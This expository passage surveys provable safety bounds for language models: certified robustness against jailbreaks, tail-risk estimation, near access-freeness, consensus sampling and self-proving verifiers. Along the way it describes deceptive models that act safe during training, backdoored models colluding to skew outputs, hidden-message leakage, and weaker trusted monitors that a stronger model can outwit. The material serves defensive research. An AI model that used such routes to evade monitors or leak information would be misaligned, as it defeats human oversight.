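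For very small changes to a prompt, researchers can prove that a defense works instead of searching for attacks that break it. Chen (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives such a proof for a defense that applies random changes to the prompt. The proof covers every possible attack, but only up to an average of 2.02 changed tokens or 6.41 added tokens, and many jailbreak prompts are paragraphs long, well beyond those limits.

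The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives three ways in which a model can still fail after adversarial training. Ordinary users may try something the red team did not, and attackers may search harder than it did. A capable system might also behave well on purpose whenever it suspects that it is in training. The Center, a nonprofit research group, therefore proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one, and training the model to lower that estimate:

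P_{x∼D}[ C(M(x)) = 1 ]

M(x) is the system's action on input x, and C is a detector that outputs 1 if an action is catastrophic. D is a broad distribution of inputs, such as all those the red team's procedure could produce. A procedure that fails to find a catastrophe today may still have a small probability of finding one, and training could reduce that probability.

Suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal features of the model are strongly active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure directly by sampling. The Center's simplest general method approximates the activations in each layer with a normal distribution and carries its mean and covariance forward to the detector. A developer could search for the input distribution with the highest estimated risk,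 then train the model to reduce the risk on it.

Averaging is also a problem for one of the Center's proposals, which fits a model of the activations by minimizing a KL divergence, an average over typical inputs. A feature that indicates whether an action is lethal could matter greatly for the risk of catastrophe yet contribute almost nothing to that average, so the fit might leave it out. Finding a measure that gives such features enough weight remains an open problem.

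Modeling one layer at a time can also discard information about how the network computed something. The Center describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again, and checks whether the two results match. They always match, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips would estimate a 50% chance of a match.

The larger assumption is that a detector can have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe while almost never flagging a useful model. The Alignment Research Center does not know how to build one. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each action slowly and treat any action it can't understand as dangerous. This fails if the stronger model can find catastrophic actions that the weaker one has no chance of recognizing. Accurate estimation is also computationally intractable in general, and the Center's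 new methods, such as the one Wu and Hilton tested, had not beaten importance sampling.

The Center hopes that rough estimates will be enough. A system that only pretends to be safe will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its estimated risk should be far higher than that of a system with no such tendency. But if the deceptive system is waiting for an input that the red team cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, D gives that input no probability, so the estimate will not include it.

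### A limit on every answer to a prompt

The max-divergence avoids averaging over answers. On a prompt x, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the updated model raises the probability of any answer:

max_y log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ]

If this is at most k, then q(y|x) ≤ e^k · p(y|x) for every answer y. Adding up both sides over the harmful answers gives

h_q(x) ≤ e^k · h_p(x)

With k = 2, the factor e^k is 7.4. If the reference model answers a prompt harmfully once in a million samples, the updated model does so at most 7.4 times in a million. If the reference model does so 30% of the time, the bound is 2.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

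An ordinary KL divergence of 2 nats on the same prompt allows far more, as the exact two-outcome bound shows:

| Harm before | Most harm after, max-divergence of 2 | Most harm after, KL divergence of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0000074 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.0074 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The max-divergence inequality also applies to harmless answers, so a small k, like a small KL divergence, does not make the updated model safe when the reference model is unsafe. If the reference model answers a jailbreak prompt harmfully 99% of the time and k is 2, the updated model answers it harmlessly at most 7.4% of the time.

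Sampling cannot establish the max-divergence, because the largest probability ratio may occur on an answer that nobody has sampled. A developer who wants to bound it on every prompt has to enforce the bound while the system writes its answer.

### Near access-freeness

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) developed such a method to keep models from copying protected works. For each work C, they take a "safe" model trained without access to C. A model is k-near access-free if, on every prompt and for every work, its divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k. With the max-divergence, the model is at most e^k times as likely as the safe model to copy the work (2^k in the paper, which measures k in bits). *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that the definition limits copying only relative to the safe model.

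Vyas and colleagues also prove a version for KL divergence, with the extra condition that the logarithm of the probability ratio must stay close to its mean except with some small probability δ, which is added to the bound on copying. The first row of the table above violates this condition because the logarithm is about 12 for the 18% of answers that are harmful and slightly below zero for the rest.

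To build a near access-free model, they split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. Call the two models a and b. The combined model gives each answer the smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1:

r(y|x) = min( a(y|x), b(y|x) ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities that models a and b give each answer. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the models. Because the smaller probability never exceeds either one, r(y|x) is at most 1/Z(x) times the probability of y under each model. If a and b overlap by half, so that Z(x) = 1/2, the combined model at most doubles the probability of any answer under either one. At least one of the two models never saw the work in question, so the combined model is at most twice as likely to reproduce the work as a model that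 never saw it.

The bound weakens quickly when the models disagree. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) gives an example with ten possible tokens. One model has memorized a token and gives it a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, while the second model gives each token 0.1. The overlap is 0.19, so the factor is 5.3. If a developer combined the models token by token and an answer had ten such positions, the bound for the whole answer would be a factor of about 16 million.

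Segal and colleagues get much smaller bounds by comparing each token's probability with the model's typical token probability before taking the minimum. They also reset most tokens to match a base model. In their tests, this gave the best protection against attacks that extract private training data, without measurably reducing quality. But their bound limits a different ratio, so it can't replace k in h_q ≤ e^k · h_p. In the ten-token example, combining relative probabilities gives each of the nine unlikely tokens about 9.5 times its probability under the first model. If those nine tokens were harmful, the probability of a harmful token would rise from 0.09 to 0.85.

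*Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) points out that taking the minimum over whole answers instead is computationally difficult for language models. Vyas and colleagues propose an alternative, which is to sample answers from an ordinary model until one has a probability under that model of at most e^κ times its probability under each safe model. If a fraction ν of the samples pass this test, the probability of returning any given answer is at most e^κ/ν times its probability under each safe model. On a prompt where κ = 2 and 1% of samples pass, that factor is 739.

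A developer with a trusted reference model can avoid this increase by sampling one answer from the updated model and, if it fails the check, sampling from the reference model instead. On every prompt, each answer's probability is then at most (e^κ + 1) times its probability under the reference model, or 8.4 times for κ = 2. This requires running both models. The system also loses the benefit of the update wherever the two models differ a lot, including where the update made the model safer.

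Near access-freeness is harder to apply to dangerous knowledge than to copyright. A model is extremely unlikely to write a long poem it never saw, but it may still work out the method in a weapons manual it never saw from ordinary chemistry, so its own harm rate need not be tiny. The user can also supply the missing material. Vyas and colleagues mention a prompt that contains the protected text and asks the model to print it. The definition still holds when the model does so, because the safe model would print the text too.

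### Consensus among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea to a developer who has several models and does not know which are safe. Suppose there are K models and at least s of them are safe. The procedure picks a model at random and samples an answer from it, and all K models calculate how likely they were to write that answer. It accepts the answer with probability

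(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all K probabilities)

The procedure abstains after R rejections. If K = 3, s = 2 and the three models give an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the procedure accepts that answer 75% of the time. If one model instead gives the answer a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it a probability of one in a million, the procedure accepts it about once in 100,000 times.

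The proof takes only a few steps. In any one round, the probability of drawing an answer is the average of all K probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest, which can't exceed the average over the s safest models. Adding up over all harmful answers and all R rounds gives

harm on prompt x ≤ R · (average h(x) of the s safest models)

This bound holds for every prompt and any definition of harm, even if an attacker controls the remaining models. For example, if the two safe models have harm rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003 on some prompt and the third always answers harmfully, the system's harm rate with R = 10 is at most 0.002. Choosing one of the three models at random would give a harm rate of about 0.33.

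To answer often enough to be useful, the system also needs a majority of its models to be safe and to overlap. If there are three models and the two safe ones overlap by 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This bound is 35% for 10 rounds. Lowering it to 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the multiplier on harm to 44. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method improves on this trade-off. They warn that the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, so the method is much better suited to short, constrained answers, such as yes or no or a chemical formula.

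Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. Two of three sources generated ordinary pictures, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the procedure never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the third source assigned zero probability to every picture except its own.

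The method works better against backdoors than against jailbreak prompts. An attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than K − s models, whereas some jailbreak prompts already work on many models. If even the safest models answer such a prompt harmfully 30% of the time, a bound of R times 0.3 is useless for any R above 3.

Risk also accumulates over repeated queries. At the earlier example's maximum harm rate of 0.002, a thousand independent attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Information leaked through hidden messages also accumulates. Each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits for R = 10, so a model could leak a 20-digit number in as few as 20 answers.

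*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) returns one of the rejected answers after R failures, and its bound on harm becomes

R · (average harm of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

Here Z is the probability of accepting an answer in one round, and ρ is the probability that the fallback answer is harmful. The paper treats the second term as negligible for large R. But if the models barely overlap, with Z = 0.001 and R = 10, the second term is 0.99 · ρ. Almost all the protection is then lost unless the method abstains instead of giving the fallback answer.

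The paper also criticizes the original method because unsafe models can collude by giving safe answers very low probabilities. The system then rejects more safe answers, so harmful ones can make up a larger share of the answers it returns. This collusion cannot raise the total probability of harm above Kalai and colleagues' bound.

### Checking each answer

All of these bounds depend on the harm rate of some reference model. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this dependence by having the model prove each answer to a separate program, the verifier. The paper first appeared as *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024).

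For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 answers 6 and supplies the integers −1 and 1 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 · 12 + 1 · 18 = 6. No pair of integers can prove the wrong answer 3, because every integer combination of 12 and 18 is a multiple of 6. An answer that the verifier accepts is therefore correct whether or not the model is reliable.

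In general, the verifier may ask the model several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects. It must have two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every input, some prover can always convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above s, however much computing power it has.

Both guarantees about the verifier hold in the worst case, but the guarantee about the model holds only on average. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on inputs drawn from the evaluation distribution μ. Such a model gives the correct answer with probability at least β − s. For instance, if β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, at least 95% of its answers are correct on average.

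Averaging matters far less here than in a KL check. On a rare or hostile input, the model may fail to prove its answer, leaving the user without a verified one. But a wrong answer still passes with probability at most s, even if the input has zero probability under μ. If s = 0.01, someone who submits 100 wrong answers has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Running the check three times with fresh randomness, and requiring it to pass each time, lowers s to one in a million.

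Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train a model to prove its answers to a verifier. Transcript learning has the model imitate conversations in which the verifier accepted the proof. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback has the model generate its own proofs and reinforces those the verifier accepts, so it works only if the model already produces some acceptable proofs. Developers have since widely used this approach with an added KL penalty. The penalty affects how well the model learns to prove its answers, but not the verifier's soundness.

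Amit and colleagues prove that the number of training examples needed for transcript learning grows with the square of the proof's length and with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed failure rate. The theorem assumes that the optimization problem is well-behaved, which they acknowledge may not be true in practice. Their experiments cover only a simple arithmetic task.

The main drawback is that a person must write the verifier and prove that it is sound for the task. The verifier must also run faster than solving the problem from scratch. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes this reliance on hand-written verifiers as a limitation of self-proving models and related work.

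Harmfulness is much harder to verify than a mathematical answer. The theory requires a definition of which answers are correct for each input, and no such definition exists for harm. The same explanation of how a pathogen spreads may help a nurse or an attacker, and the text alone isn't enough to tell who will use it. Proving an answer correct doesn't make it safe, and a proof that a synthesis route works would make the answer more dangerous. Some harms also provably can't be detected in the output. Kalai and colleagues cite such results for hidden messages in images and text, and for some security flaws planted in code.

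A developer could train a classifier to act as the verifier, but its error rate would normally be an average over test examples, which doesn't bound the error on any one prompt. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives an algorithm with a stronger guarantee. It accepts a proof only if every candidate verifier consistent with the training data accepts it. If one of the candidates is perfect, the algorithm never accepts a faulty proof on any problem. However, the number of training examples in the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and a verifier with 100 yes-or-no settings has about 10³⁰ possible versions. If the verifier has to judge harm instead of proofs, there may also be no perfect candidate.

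Human reviewers don't meet the theory's assumptions either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical results assume the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. A tired or hurried reviewer will sometimes skip a step, and a persuasive model can take advantage of that.

Verification is more promising for narrow properties with a formal definition. A developer could require a coding agent to prove that its program never writes outside one folder, and reject any program without a valid proof. This would provide a worst-case guarantee against one kind of damage, regardless of the prompt.
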